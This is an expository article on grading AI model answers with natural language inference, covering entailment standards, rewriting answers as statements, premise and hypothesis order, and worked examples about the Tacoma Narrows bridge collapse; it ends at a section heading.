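# Grading model answers with natural language inference: entailment, key points and sentences that make several claims

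## What natural language inference is and how it came to be used for grading

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is taken as given. The verdict is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle the matter either way. Computational linguists began holding contests on the task in 2005 under an older name, recognizing textual entailment, with practical uses such as search, summarisation and question answering in mind. Its use in grading came a little later. When an examiner compares an answer that an AI system has given in its own words (the model answer) with a correct answer the examiner has written (the reference answer), part of the work is much like NLI.

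Systems in the first contests only had to answer yes or no. The main task gained a third label in 2008, and *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, gives examples of each label. A news item reporting that a drummer has passed away and adding "He was 66" entails that he died at 66. An item about cheaper food pulling down British inflation contradicts the hypothesis that food prices are on the increase. An item about an admiral who was in charge of the Russian navy when the submarine Kursk sank leaves open whether he caused the disaster. The organisers labelled this last case "unknown", which later work calls "neutral".

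Entailment is not symmetric. "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the book could be a cookbook. So anyone grading with NLI has to choose which of the two answers is the premise, and the choice changes what the grade means.

### A standard looser than logic

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives the definition that became standard in NLI, which depends on readers instead. A text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

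The words "most likely" allow a pair to count as entailment even when the inference isn't certain. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from PASCAL, the European research network behind the first contest, includes a premise about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, paired with the claim that he died in 1993. Strictly, the claim doesn't follow, since he could have been wounded in the shooting and died the next year. The organisers marked the pair as entailment anyway, because the inference was very probable.

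Entailment in NLI can also depend on background knowledge. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "there are Algerians in France", even though Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. Korman, Mack and colleagues give this example in *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical review of the definition. They also point out that "most of the passengers survived" entails, in this sense, that some died. This doesn't follow logically, because "most survived" is also true if all of them did, but a competent reader assumes that the writer would have mentioned it if everyone had lived.

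In a few cases, the reader's standard is narrower than logical entailment. Every tautology follows logically from every text, and a hard theorem follows from its axioms, but no ordinary reader would draw either inference. Korman and colleagues also object that the standard definition depends on whatever readers happen to infer. Readers infer from a sentence in broken English that its author is not a native speaker, but nobody wants to count that as entailment. They propose asking instead what a reader would be justified in inferring from the proposition that the text expresses.

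Most of this looseness suits grading, since an examiner doesn't make a student prove that Paris is in France. But it also means that borderline pairs have no certain label. In the 2005 contest, two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, a moderate level after allowing for chance agreement. The organisers threw out the disputed pairs and then others that looked controversial, about a third of the examples in all. Nobody filters real answers this way, so a grader should expect more doubtful cases than the contest data contain.

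Under the annotators' rules, a pair failed if any part of the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise. This is harmless when the hypothesis is a short sentence that makes one point, but reference answers often make several.

### What an NLI model takes in and returns

An NLI model is a classifier. Its input is a pair of texts, in order, and its output is three probabilities, one for each label, which sum to one:

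P(entailment) + P(contradiction) + P(neutral) = 1

For the pair about food prices, a good model might return 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03 (invented figures, but the pattern is typical). Developers train such models on large collections of labelled pairs. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) graded answers with a model trained on 885,242 pairs. They put the model answer in the first text and the reference answer in the second, and included the question in both to give the NLI model context.

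The simplest way to turn the three probabilities into a mark is to take the label with the highest one. Balamurali and Cheng used only the entailment probability as their measure of meaning, reasoning that neither of the other two labels is evidence of a match. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, also computed a margin, the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability. An answer that conflicts with the reference and one that has little to do with it would both have a low entailment probability, but only the first would have a strongly negative margin.

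The entailment probability is the model's estimate of the chance that "entailment" is the right label for the premise and hypothesis as a whole. A value of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the premise covers 60% of the hypothesis.

### Why comparing words is not enough

A simpler alternative is to compare strings. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, combining the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) explains that a correct answer can share few words with the reference and a wrong answer can share many. For a science question on how to separate salt from water, the reference was "The water was evaporated, leaving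 the salt." A student wrote "The water dried up and left the salt", which is right but has a token F1 of only 0.53 if every word counts. Swapping two nouns in the reference gives "The salt was evaporated, leaving the water", which is nonsense but scores a perfect 1. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that exact match rejected 48 of 115 answers that human annotators had judged correct, or 42%, though it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A laxer rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference string, rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Balamurali and Cheng compared token F1, using a pass mark of 0.5, with human verdicts on 3,000 model answers. The two agreed on only about 29%, because a correct answer of several sentences shares too small a fraction of its words with a short reference.

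### From question answering to marking

Researchers used entailment to answer questions before they used it to grade answers. In *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Harabagiu and Hickl (2006) added an entailment component to a system that searched documents and ranked candidate answers. The component tested each candidate against the question, dropped the ones that failed and re-ranked the rest. On questions where the system could tell what type of answer to look for, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 44.1%. Using entailment earlier, to rank the passages from which the system drew its answers, raised accuracy to 52.4%. The system used entailment to choose answers rather than grade them, and did not compare candidates with a reference answer.

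Entailment research turned to marking in 2013 at SemEval, a recurring set of contests for programs that analyse meaning. Task 7 that year brought together researchers who built tutoring software and researchers who worked on entailment. A tutoring program has a stock of questions with reference answers, and after each reply it must decide whether to confirm the answer or help the student. The organisers wanted a method that would work on a new subject given only a question and a reference answer.

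Their corpus has two parts. Beetle holds about 3,000 answers to 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics, from students who were typing to a tutoring program. SciEntsBank holds about 10,000 answers to 197 assessment questions across 15 areas of science. Each answer is a sentence or two long and carries one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer |
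| Partially correct, incomplete | some of the information in the reference, but not all |
| Contradictory | explicitly conflicts with the reference |
| Irrelevant | on the subject, but without the necessary information |
| Non-domain | no subject content, such as "I don't know" |

Dzikovska and colleagues recast marking as entailment on the expectation that a correct student answer should entail the reference answer and an incorrect one should not. But students leave out what the question has already told them, and reference answers often repeat it. One question asked how to tell which of two minerals, one brown and one black, is harder. The reference answer said that the harder mineral will scratch the other, and that if the black one is harder, the brown one will have a scratch. A student wrote only "The harder will leave a scratch on the other." So the organisers combined the question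 and the student answer into the premise and kept the reference answer as the hypothesis. Groza and Szabo (2015), in *Enacting textual entailment and ontologies for automated essay grading in chemical domain*, later expressed the same idea as a formula. If q is the question, s the student answer and r the reference answer, the student answer is correct if q ∧ s ⇒ r, and contradictory if q ∧ s ⇒ ¬r.

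To check whether entailment in this sense matches what teachers mark as correct, the organisers had people judge entailment on a sample of the corpus and compared the results with the existing labels. Answers with any label other than "correct" never entailed the reference answer. But some answers labelled "correct" did not entail all of it, because they relied on assumed or inferred information that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The markers had given these answers credit for understanding, and they usually did entail a substantial part of the reference.

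The exercise's most useful finding for grading with NLI is probably that an answer is very likely right when a careful reader finds entailment, but a lack of entailment is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. However, the organisers gave no counts for the sample. The judges were people, so the result is about entailment as a standard and doesn't show how well any program can apply it.

The organisers also offered versions of the task with fewer labels, closer to the older entailment contests. In the three-way version, an answer was correct, contradictory or incorrect. The "incorrect" label covered partially correct answers (about a quarter of the training data), irrelevant answers and "I don't know"s. A student who gave most of the explanation therefore got the same label as one who gave none of it. A pilot task broke each reference answer into small parts called facets to allow finer grading,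 but only one team entered it.

Nine teams took part in the main task. In the two-way version (correct or incorrect), only four of the nine systems beat the organisers' word-overlap baseline on average. The best scored 0.720 against the baseline's 0.682, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No system beat the baseline on Beetle questions that were absent from the training data. Not all the entries were entailment systems, and most relied on some measure of text similarity, so the task was not a clean test of using entailment for grading. Still, the results made it hard to argue in 2013 that a school should switch from counting shared words.

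Zhao and Li had three large language models score 996 SciEntsBank answers. The models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 87% to 91% of the time, compared with about 76% for the best combination of length and word-overlap measures. Language models still have trouble with partially correct answers. Cong and colleagues ran 17 smaller open-weight models on both parts of the corpus with all five labels. On the answers that were hardest to grade, the models tended to choose "partially correct" whatever the true label was, and they often labelled partially correct answers as fully correct.

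### Four answers about a bridge

A small example shows the trouble with half-right answers. Suppose the question is when and why the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and the reference answer is "It collapsed on 7 November 1940 because a wind of about 40 miles an hour set off aeroelastic flutter, and no person died." Aeroelastic flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration in which the wind moves the structure and the movement changes the force of the wind on it. There are four model answers to grade.

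- Answer A: "Wind-induced flutter brought it down on 7 November 1940."
- Answer B: "It fell in November 1940."
- Answer C: "On 7 November 1940 wind-induced flutter destroyed it, killing twelve people."
- Answer D: "An earthquake brought it down on 7 November 1940."

Answer A leaves out the wind speed and the fact that nobody died, but the question wasn't about either. Answer B is entirely true but gives neither the cause nor the day. Answer C includes everything in A and adds a false claim that twelve people died. Answer D gives the exact date but the wrong cause. What mark out of ten should each answer get, and should C score higher or lower than B?

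## Turning the question and the answers into statements that can be compared

Nobody can tell whether answer B, "It fell in November 1940", is true without knowing what "it" refers to. Many answers leave out even more of the question. *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (Yao and Barbosa, 2024) discusses the question "Where is the TV show The Curse of Oak Island filmed?", for which the reference answer is just "Oak Island". A place name by itself is neither true nor false. The same is true of "yes", which is the reference answer in an example from Balamurali and Cheng. The question there is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the model answer explains that both were American.

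An NLI model estimates whether the hypothesis is true given the premise, so both texts must be statements that can be true or false. A bare answer such as "yes" or "Oak Island" has to be combined with its question to become one. If the classifier gets only the bare answer, it still returns its three probabilities, which don't show that the comparison made no sense.

### Three ways to add the question

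One remedy is to rewrite the question and answer as a single declarative sentence. Another is to keep both answers unchanged and use a fixed template to put the question before each. A third is to add the question only to the premise. The table shows what each method does to answer B when the model answer is the premise and the reference answer is the hypothesis. "[Question]" stands for "When and why did the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?"

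| Method | Premise, from answer B | Hypothesis, from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting as a statement | The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in November 1940. | The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940 because a wind of about 40 miles an hour set off aeroelastic flutter, and no person died. |
| Template | question: [Question] answer: It fell in November 1940. | question: [Question] ground truth: It collapsed on 7 November 1940 because … |
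| Question in the premise | [Question] It fell in November 1940. | It collapsed on 7 November 1940 because … |

Rewriting a question and its answer as a statement gives the NLI model input that resembles its training data, since the standard training collections pair one plain sentence with another. The organisers of the first entailment contest had already turned some questions and answers into statements by hand. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) automated this step in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. From "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz", their system produces "Liz called Taylor."

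Grammar rules are not enough to turn every question and answer into a correct statement. To convert "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's", a program has to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy" and add the word "to". The rule-based version of the system wrote that Madonna was born "in August 16, 1958", while a neural network trained on human rewritings correctly wrote "on". The network's output matched a human-written sentence exactly in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the source of the questions. These figures understate its quality because most question-answer pairs have more than one good rewriting. When Demszky and colleagues asked people to rate how complete the sentences were on a scale of 1 to 5, the network's sentences scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points below the human-written ones, which scored 4.8.

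They left out yes/no questions. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) added several thousand yes/no pairs to the same training data. In *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*, Mo, Fetahu and colleagues (2024) built a rewriter specifically for yes/no questions.

Today a prompted language model usually does this rewriting. Yao and Barbosa gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples, and its sentences were about as close to human ones as those of a specially trained model. In one of their cases, the question was where the body best absorbs Fe, and the model answer was "Iron is best absorbed in the small intestine." The reference, "in the duodenum", entails nothing about iron on its own. Once it had been rewritten as "Fe is best absorbed in the body in the duodenum", the NLI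 step labelled it as entailing the model answer, an inference that requires knowing that Fe is iron and that the duodenum is part of the small intestine.

The template is easy to program and avoids rewriting errors because it needs no rewriting model. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses the same method to test whether two answers sampled from one model mean the same thing. When the NLI model is a prompted language model, the question doesn't need to be repeated with each answer. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives the model the question once, lists the two answers and asks whether the first entails the second.

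The drawback is that a small NLI classifier was probably trained on few inputs of this form, and has to infer that "question: … answer: yes" is a claim. Balamurali and Cheng found that measures with access to the question consistently agreed better with human verdicts than measures without it. This is limited evidence for the template, because the measures without the question were word overlap and general similarity scores, and Balamurali and Cheng did not run the same NLI model with and without the question.

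The organisers of the 2013 marking contest **added the question to the premise**. This leaves the reference as the examiner wrote it. It works when the reference is a full sentence but fails when the reference is "yes", because the hypothesis then has no truth value. The question can also give away part of the answer. The bridge question presupposes that the bridge collapsed, so a grader that gave a separate point for "the bridge collapsed" might award it to a student who wrote "I don't know".

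None of these studies compared all three methods on the same graded answers. For a small NLI model and short questions, rewriting seems the best default. The case for the template gets stronger as questions get longer, and the error counts below show why.

### Making a sentence stand alone

Adding the question can still leave parts of an answer unclear. If a model answer runs to several sentences, the third may begin "This made it twist", where "this" refers to something in the second. Comparing that sentence on its own requires rewriting it first, which is called decontextualization. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the term with two conditions. A reader must be able to interpret the new sentence without any context, and the new sentence must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original, read in its context, is true.

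The main example is a sentence from a Wikipedia page on Croatia at the football World Cup, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". An annotator replaced "Their" with the name of the team and inserted "in the FIFA World Cup", which the page title had made obvious. Other common edits are completing a partial name ("Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin") and deleting a linking phrase such as "for instance".

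The definition deliberately leaves out what a sentence suggests without stating. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and the reply is the sentence about the 2018 final. The reply clearly means "no", but the decontextualized sentence only has to report Croatia's best result and may leave the "no" unstated. If the reference answer is "Croatia has never won the World Cup", the NLI model has to make that inference itself.

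About 10% of the Wikipedia sentences could not stand alone after small edits, often because they were part of a story or depended heavily on the sentences before them. Choi and colleagues found Wikipedia easier to work with than news or fiction. On 100 sentences that needed editing, two of the researchers judged 67.5% of their best model's rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model usually failed by leaving something unresolved, and it rarely made up facts.

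Their model was trained on about 11,000 human examples. *Get the gist?* (2023) replaced such training with a prompt containing a few examples, and current systems mostly rely on prompts too. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) are a sensible template for grading. The language model may replace a pronoun, partial name or abbreviation only with a full form that it can find in the question or the surrounding text. When that leaves a sentence ambiguous, the model must stop and report that it can't rewrite it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure that also restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. In grading, that is safe only if the restored material comes from the student's own answer. Answer B omits the cause of the collapse, so a rewriter that added it would be supplying a point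 the student didn't make.

### A pipeline for checking answers against a passage

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) ran the best-known test of these steps together in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* They checked whether a source passage supported the answer a question-answering system had picked out of it, rather than comparing answers with a reference. One model turned the question and the proposed answer into a statement, which became the hypothesis. Another decontextualized the sentence in the passage that contained the answer, and this became the premise. An NLI model then judged the pair.

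The difference matters because such a test should reject a correct answer when the evidence doesn't fully support it. When asked who plays the bad guy in the series *The Good Place*, the system correctly answered "Ted Danson". The NLI model rejected the answer because the sentence the system had found says that Danson plays a character called Michael, but not that Michael is the bad guy. Rejection is the right result for a tool that checks evidence, but an examiner with "Ted Danson" as the reference answer would call it a marking error.

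Chen and colleagues first tried an NLI model trained only on a standard collection of sentence pairs. They tested it on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers a question-answering system proposed for unanswerable questions, and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones.

They then removed the steps one at a time and measured how accurate the system was when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy fell when they replaced the rewritten statement with the raw question followed by the answer, and also when they used the original sentence from the passage without decontextualizing it. The first result is direct evidence that rewriting the question and answer as a statement works better than joining them, at least for an NLI model of that generation. The evidence for decontextualization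 is less consistent, because on two of the five datasets the NLI model did better with the full passage than with the single rewritten sentence.

Models trained only on standard NLI data were poor verifiers on their own across the five datasets. Training on pairs converted from question-answering data made them roughly as good as the question-answering system's own confidence score, and combining the two signals worked better than either alone. On the 20% of questions where the system was most confident, the combination raised its F1 score from 81.6 to 87.1. These results are now old, and comparing an answer with a passage is a different task from comparing it with a reference. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a good score on an NLI benchmark will carry over to answers.

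### How a rewriting error gets into the mark

The NLI model receives only the rewritten answer. If the rewriting is wrong, the mark will be wrong even if the model correctly judges the text it receives.

Chen and colleagues checked 300 of their system's errors by hand and traced 18 to the rewriting steps. All 11 decontextualization errors led the system to reject a correct answer. In one, the rewriter left "The work" where it should have written "The Art of War", so the premise didn't support the statement that Sun Tzu wrote that book. Of the 7 errors in converting questions, 5 led the system to accept a wrong answer. Conversion errors typically start with an answer of the wrong type. Given "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer "Mike Pence", the converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". Many passages would support that statement,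 which was true at the time, even though it doesn't give his age.

The same can happen to the bridge answers. If the rewriter drops "killing twelve people" from answer C, C becomes answer A and its false claim disappears. If the rewriter has seen the reference, it may add the wind to answer B. Demszky and colleagues hid the source passage from the people who wrote their training sentences for this reason, and a grader should hide the reference from the rewriter. The prompt used in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) to turn multiple-choice options into statements tells the model to keep the original wording and omit nothing.

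*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent check on rewriting. Its CAP-Statements dataset holds 11,000 triples of question, answer and statement, generated by a language model to train the rewriter for the CAP score, which compares the two resulting statements by NLI. A small model trained on 8,800 of the triples reproduced the expected statement exactly in 76.7% of test cases. This result isn't comparable with the 45% to 57% of 2018, because here one language model wrote all the target sentences in one style.

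Annotators also read 1,353 generated statements and found 90.0% of them correct. That average hides a large difference between types of question:

| Type of question | Meaning changed | Failed as a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blank to fill | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short question | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Question after one or more sentences of context | 9.6% | 32.9% |

Most of the outright failures joined the question and answer almost word for word. The result is awkward but loses little information, and the NLI model gets roughly what the template would have given it. The 9.6% are worse because they read like good statements but mean something else. The answers in CAP-Statements are also only a phrase or a short sentence each, and paragraph-length model answers are probably even harder to turn into one sentence.

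Reading a sample of the statements before trusting any scores can catch such errors. The reader needs to see the question, the original answer and the rewritten statement side by side, but not the NLI label, which might sway the judgement. Yotkova and colleagues used four verdicts that work well for this: correct, ungrammatical but with the meaning intact, changed in meaning, and failed. The sample should include enough of each type of question, since a random hundred from a set of mostly short questions would include few long ones. Even if the reader finds no errors in 100 statements, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

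Running the rewriter twice helps to find doubtful cases. When Yao and Barbosa repeated their conversions with different random seeds, 84% to 87% of the sentences came out identical, depending on the dataset. The sentences that differ are a good place to start checking, though a rewriter can make the same mistake every time. The examiner should check every reference answer, not just a sample, or write them as full statements to begin with, because there is usually only one per question and a mistake in rewriting it affects the mark of every answer to that question.

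## Choosing which text is the premise and which the hypothesis

Once both answers are full statements, an examiner can compare them in either order. The coverage check uses the model answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, so the NLI model estimates whether the answer contains everything in the reference. The addition check swaps the two, so the NLI model estimates whether the reference supports everything in the answer. This check fails when the answer adds something.

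Published graders differ on the order. Balamurali and Cheng use the coverage check, with the student's answer as the premise, as the organisers of the 2013 marking contest did. Cong and colleagues use the reference as the premise. A very short answer can then get a high entailment probability if the reference supports it, so they also count the segments of the reference that the answer leaves out. The entailment probabilities in the two papers therefore measure different things.

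### Four possible outcomes

Entailment between two texts can run one way, the other way, both ways or neither. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) sorts pairs of phrases into these four groups, and checking entailment in both directions sorts model answers the same way. The table uses one of that paper's examples, "John shopped in IKEA", as the reference.

| Coverage check | Addition check | Relation to the reference | Example answer |
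|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Same content | John did some shopping at IKEA. |
| Passes | Fails | Everything in the reference, plus something more | John shopped in IKEA on Sunday. |
| Fails | Passes | Less than the reference, but nothing unsupported | John went to IKEA. |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong, different, or both incomplete and extended | John fell ill in IKEA. |

The last row includes plain errors, correct answers that differ from the reference, and answers that cover half the reference and add a detail it lacks. A failed check can mean either neutral or contradiction, and a contradiction label identifies some of the errors.

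Contradiction, unlike entailment, should hold in both directions or in neither. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models for this symmetry and found that they broke it on 49 of 495 pairs. An examiner who runs the NLI model in both directions can therefore test it without any extra runs, and look by hand at any pair with a contradiction in only one direction.

The scheme also needs a model that can distinguish the direction of entailment. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* trained a small language model to separate paraphrases from pairs in which only the first phrase entails the second. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 26.9. A version that could not use the order of the phrases scored 19.8, so the order helped very little. Those models are old and small, but small classifiers are still popular for grading because they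 are cheap to run, and it is worth testing one on a few dozen pairs in both orders before using it.

### The bridge answers in both directions

The reference for the Tacoma Narrows question was "It collapsed on 7 November 1940 because a wind of about 40 miles an hour set off aeroelastic flutter, and no person died." A careful reader would label the four answers like this:

| Answer | Coverage check | Addition check |
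|---|---|---|
| A: flutter, 7 November 1940 | neutral | entailment |
| B: November 1940 | neutral | entailment |
| C: flutter, 7 November 1940, twelve people killed | contradiction | contradiction |
| D: earthquake, 7 November 1940 | contradiction | contradiction |

A and B get the same result, although only A gives the cause and the exact day. A fails the coverage check only because it omits the wind speed and the absence of deaths, which nobody asked about. C and D also get the same result, although C has the right cause.

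Some of this is the examiner's fault for writing too much into the reference. Suppose the examiner cuts it down to what the question asks: "It collapsed on 7 November 1940 because wind set off aeroelastic flutter." The same grader then gives each answer a different outcome. A passes both checks, B passes only the addition check, C passes only the coverage check and D passes neither.

However, the shorter reference lets C pass the coverage check despite its twelve invented deaths, because the examiner has deleted the only words that contradicted them. B still gets the same result as "It fell on 7 November 1940", even though that answer has the full date.

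### Why the coverage check misses false additions

Strict entailment is monotonic, which means that adding premises never undoes a conclusion. If P entails R, then P and Q entail R, whatever Q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* derives this from the definition of entailment in classical logic. Adding Q can only rule out situations in which P is true, and R is still true in any that remain.

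Answer C consists of answer A plus a claim about deaths. Since A entails the shorter reference, so does C, and so would A followed by any other text, even nonsense. An answer that contradicts itself can also pass. "It fell on 7 November 1940. It fell on 8 November 1940" strictly entails that it fell on the 7th, so a student who isn't sure could list several dates and pass if one of them is right.

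Feng and colleagues guard against both tricks in FactForm, a grader in which a language model fills in a fixed form and a program calculates the mark. An answer that offers several candidates gets 0.25 instead of 1. A false statement about what the question asked cuts the mark to a quarter, even if the answer also matches the reference.

NLI judges entailment by what a reader would infer, which is a looser standard than logic, so extra information can weaken a conclusion. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives the example "A group of people perform on a stage", which suggests that they are performing for an audience until one learns that they are at a rehearsal. An NLI model can therefore sometimes be right to stop predicting entailment when information is added to the premise, but only if that information bears on the hypothesis.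 Learning that twelve people died in the collapse, for example, wouldn't make a reader doubt its date or cause.

### What the addition check gets wrong

An answer passes the addition check most easily by claiming little. "It fell in the twentieth century" passes, and so does "It fell". But the check fails a full and correct answer that adds one fact to the reference. If a student gives answer A and adds that a dog died in a car left on the bridge, the addition is true, but the right label is neutral because the reference doesn't mention it. With the shorter reference, the right label for C's claim of twelve deaths is also neutral. The check can't distinguish true additions from invented ones unless the reference covers the point.

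A 2026 contest showed how this affects the people whose text is graded. In one task of CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking contests, systems wrote fact-checking articles, and part of their score came from NLI comparisons with a human-written reference. The scorer cut both articles into three-sentence chunks, then averaged how well each chunk from either article matched its best counterpart in the other. In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026), whose team came second of 11, report that adding one stock sentence to the opening lowered their entailment score by 0.032 because the extra text matched nothing in the reference. They concluded that it was safest to keep the number of chunks fixed. That was a sensible response to the scoring, which gave them a reason to leave out text whether or not it was true.

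Giving the addition check a larger premise partly solves this problem. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) treats a sentence in a response as unsupported only if neither the reference answer nor the passage it cites entails it. A true detail from the passage then counts as supported. The paper still advises caution with the resulting figure because the classifier may miss valid paraphrases.

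Examiners usually want something between the two checks. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) accept an answer in place of the reference if it contains at least the same relevant information and doesn't add anything misleading or too much superfluous information. They collected over 23,000 human judgements using these criteria, and two raters of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that didn't match a reference exactly. Some were better than the reference. For example, when asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", while the reference had only "HIV/AIDS".

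The coverage check is a fair test of the first condition. The second condition is less strict than the addition check, because it allows extra information that is true and relevant. Applying it requires knowing which additions are true, and a grader can't learn that from a reference that neither confirms nor contradicts them.

### Accepting an answer that passes either check

*RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing language models as biomedical assistants, lists three ways to combine the results from the two directions into one verdict: require entailment in both directions, accept entailment in one direction with neutral in the other, or average the two entailment scores.

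The best evidence for accepting either direction comes from Yao and Barbosa, who worked in 2024 with models that are now long out of date. They call an answer superior if it entails the reference, inferior if the reference entails it, and equivalent if both are true. They counted all three as correct and rejected only answers with no entailment in either direction.

GPT-3.5, which had rewritten the answers as statements, also did the NLI. Yao and Barbosa compared its verdicts with human marks in EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems. On GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions from real web searches, the figures were as follows:

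| Grader | Agreement with the human marks |
|---|---|
| Lexical match (is the reference string in the answer?) | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 asked directly whether the answer is correct | 80.9% |
| The same, with the best of four other prompts | 86.0% |
| Entailment in either direction, small open models | 85.0% |
| Entailment in either direction, GPT-3.5 | 90.1% |
| A second human | 96.6% |

In the rows that use GPT-3.5, the model did about four points better with two entailment questions than with the best direct prompt, and nine points better than with the plain one. The advantage was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where the entailment method reached 95.3% on GPT-4's answers and the plain prompt 92.4%. It disappeared for the oldest of the five systems, which copied short phrases from documents, so grading its answers took little understanding of language. Finding out whether entailment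 still helps a much stronger judge would require tests with current models.

Of 15,045 answers to Natural Questions, this method classed 67% as equivalent to the reference, 3% as superior only, 7% as inferior only and 23% as neither. People did not consistently judge superior-only answers to be better than equivalent ones. On TriviaQA, the odds that people had accepted a superior-only answer were about a sixth of the odds for an equivalent one, which could reflect false additions or labelling errors by GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, the superior-only answers did slightly better than the equivalent ones.

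### Does this let vague answers through?

A system could score well under this rule by being vague. If the reference is a street address, the rule counts "in Europe" as correct, even though it may be an inferior answer.

Yao and Barbosa reply that EVOUNA's human markers had instructions to accept any level of detail, and that few answers are affected. When they tried rejecting all inferior-only answers, agreement on GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions stayed at 90.1%. This reply is weaker than it looks, because reversing the verdict on a group of answers leaves overall agreement unchanged only if people had accepted about half of the group. Always accepting these answers or always rejecting them was therefore about as good as tossing a coin. The answers also came from systems that hadn't been trained to exploit the rule. A developer who trained a model against such a grader would probably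 get many more vague answers.

Yao and Barbosa gave inferior-only answers partial marks. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write out the steps from the reference to the answer and mark any outside facts or assumptions. Getting from "Oak Island" to "Nova Scotia" takes one outside fact, that the island is in Nova Scotia. A longer or harder inference gets a lower mark. One version deducts 10 points for each step, 3 for each outside fact and 5 for each assumption. In another, GPT-3.5 rates the difficulty from 1 to 5.

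They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random answer people accepted scores higher than a random one they rejected. Both versions reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 for asking GPT-3.5 to rate the answer directly and 0.78 for token F1. But the length of an inference doesn't reliably show how much information is missing. Inferring "1940" from "7 November 1940" takes one trivial step and no outside facts. Answers A and B would both lose almost none of their score, since each only omits something from the reference.

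In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) directly measure how detailed an answer is. They defend coarse answers with an example in which ChatGPT, asked more than once when Mark Bils was born, answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. It had apparently learned the year but made up the day and month. A grader that accepts only the full date would reject "1958" along with the made-up dates, so a model would not score better by giving only the year.

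Their method lists correct answers from the most detailed to the least. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list could run from the Barbican Centre to London to the UK. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level. A separate score for informativeness is

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the most detailed level that the answer matches and λ sets how fast the value falls. An answer that matches nothing gets 0. With λ = 0.5, for instance, the three levels are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A language model wrote such lists for 12,452 questions, with 2.9 answers each on average.

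The lists need a limit on how vague an answer can be, and Yona and colleagues have a good test for this. An answer is trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" is trivial for "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it works for anybody. In a hand-checked sample of the lists, 6% of cases failed this test, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

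Yona and colleagues match answers to levels by shared words, but the coverage check would also work. The examiner runs it against each level, starting with the most detailed, and stops at the first one the answer entails. This gives vague answers less credit without using the addition check. The method works for a date or a place, but not for answer B as a whole, which is vague about the day and omits the cause.

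### CAP, a weighted score from both directions

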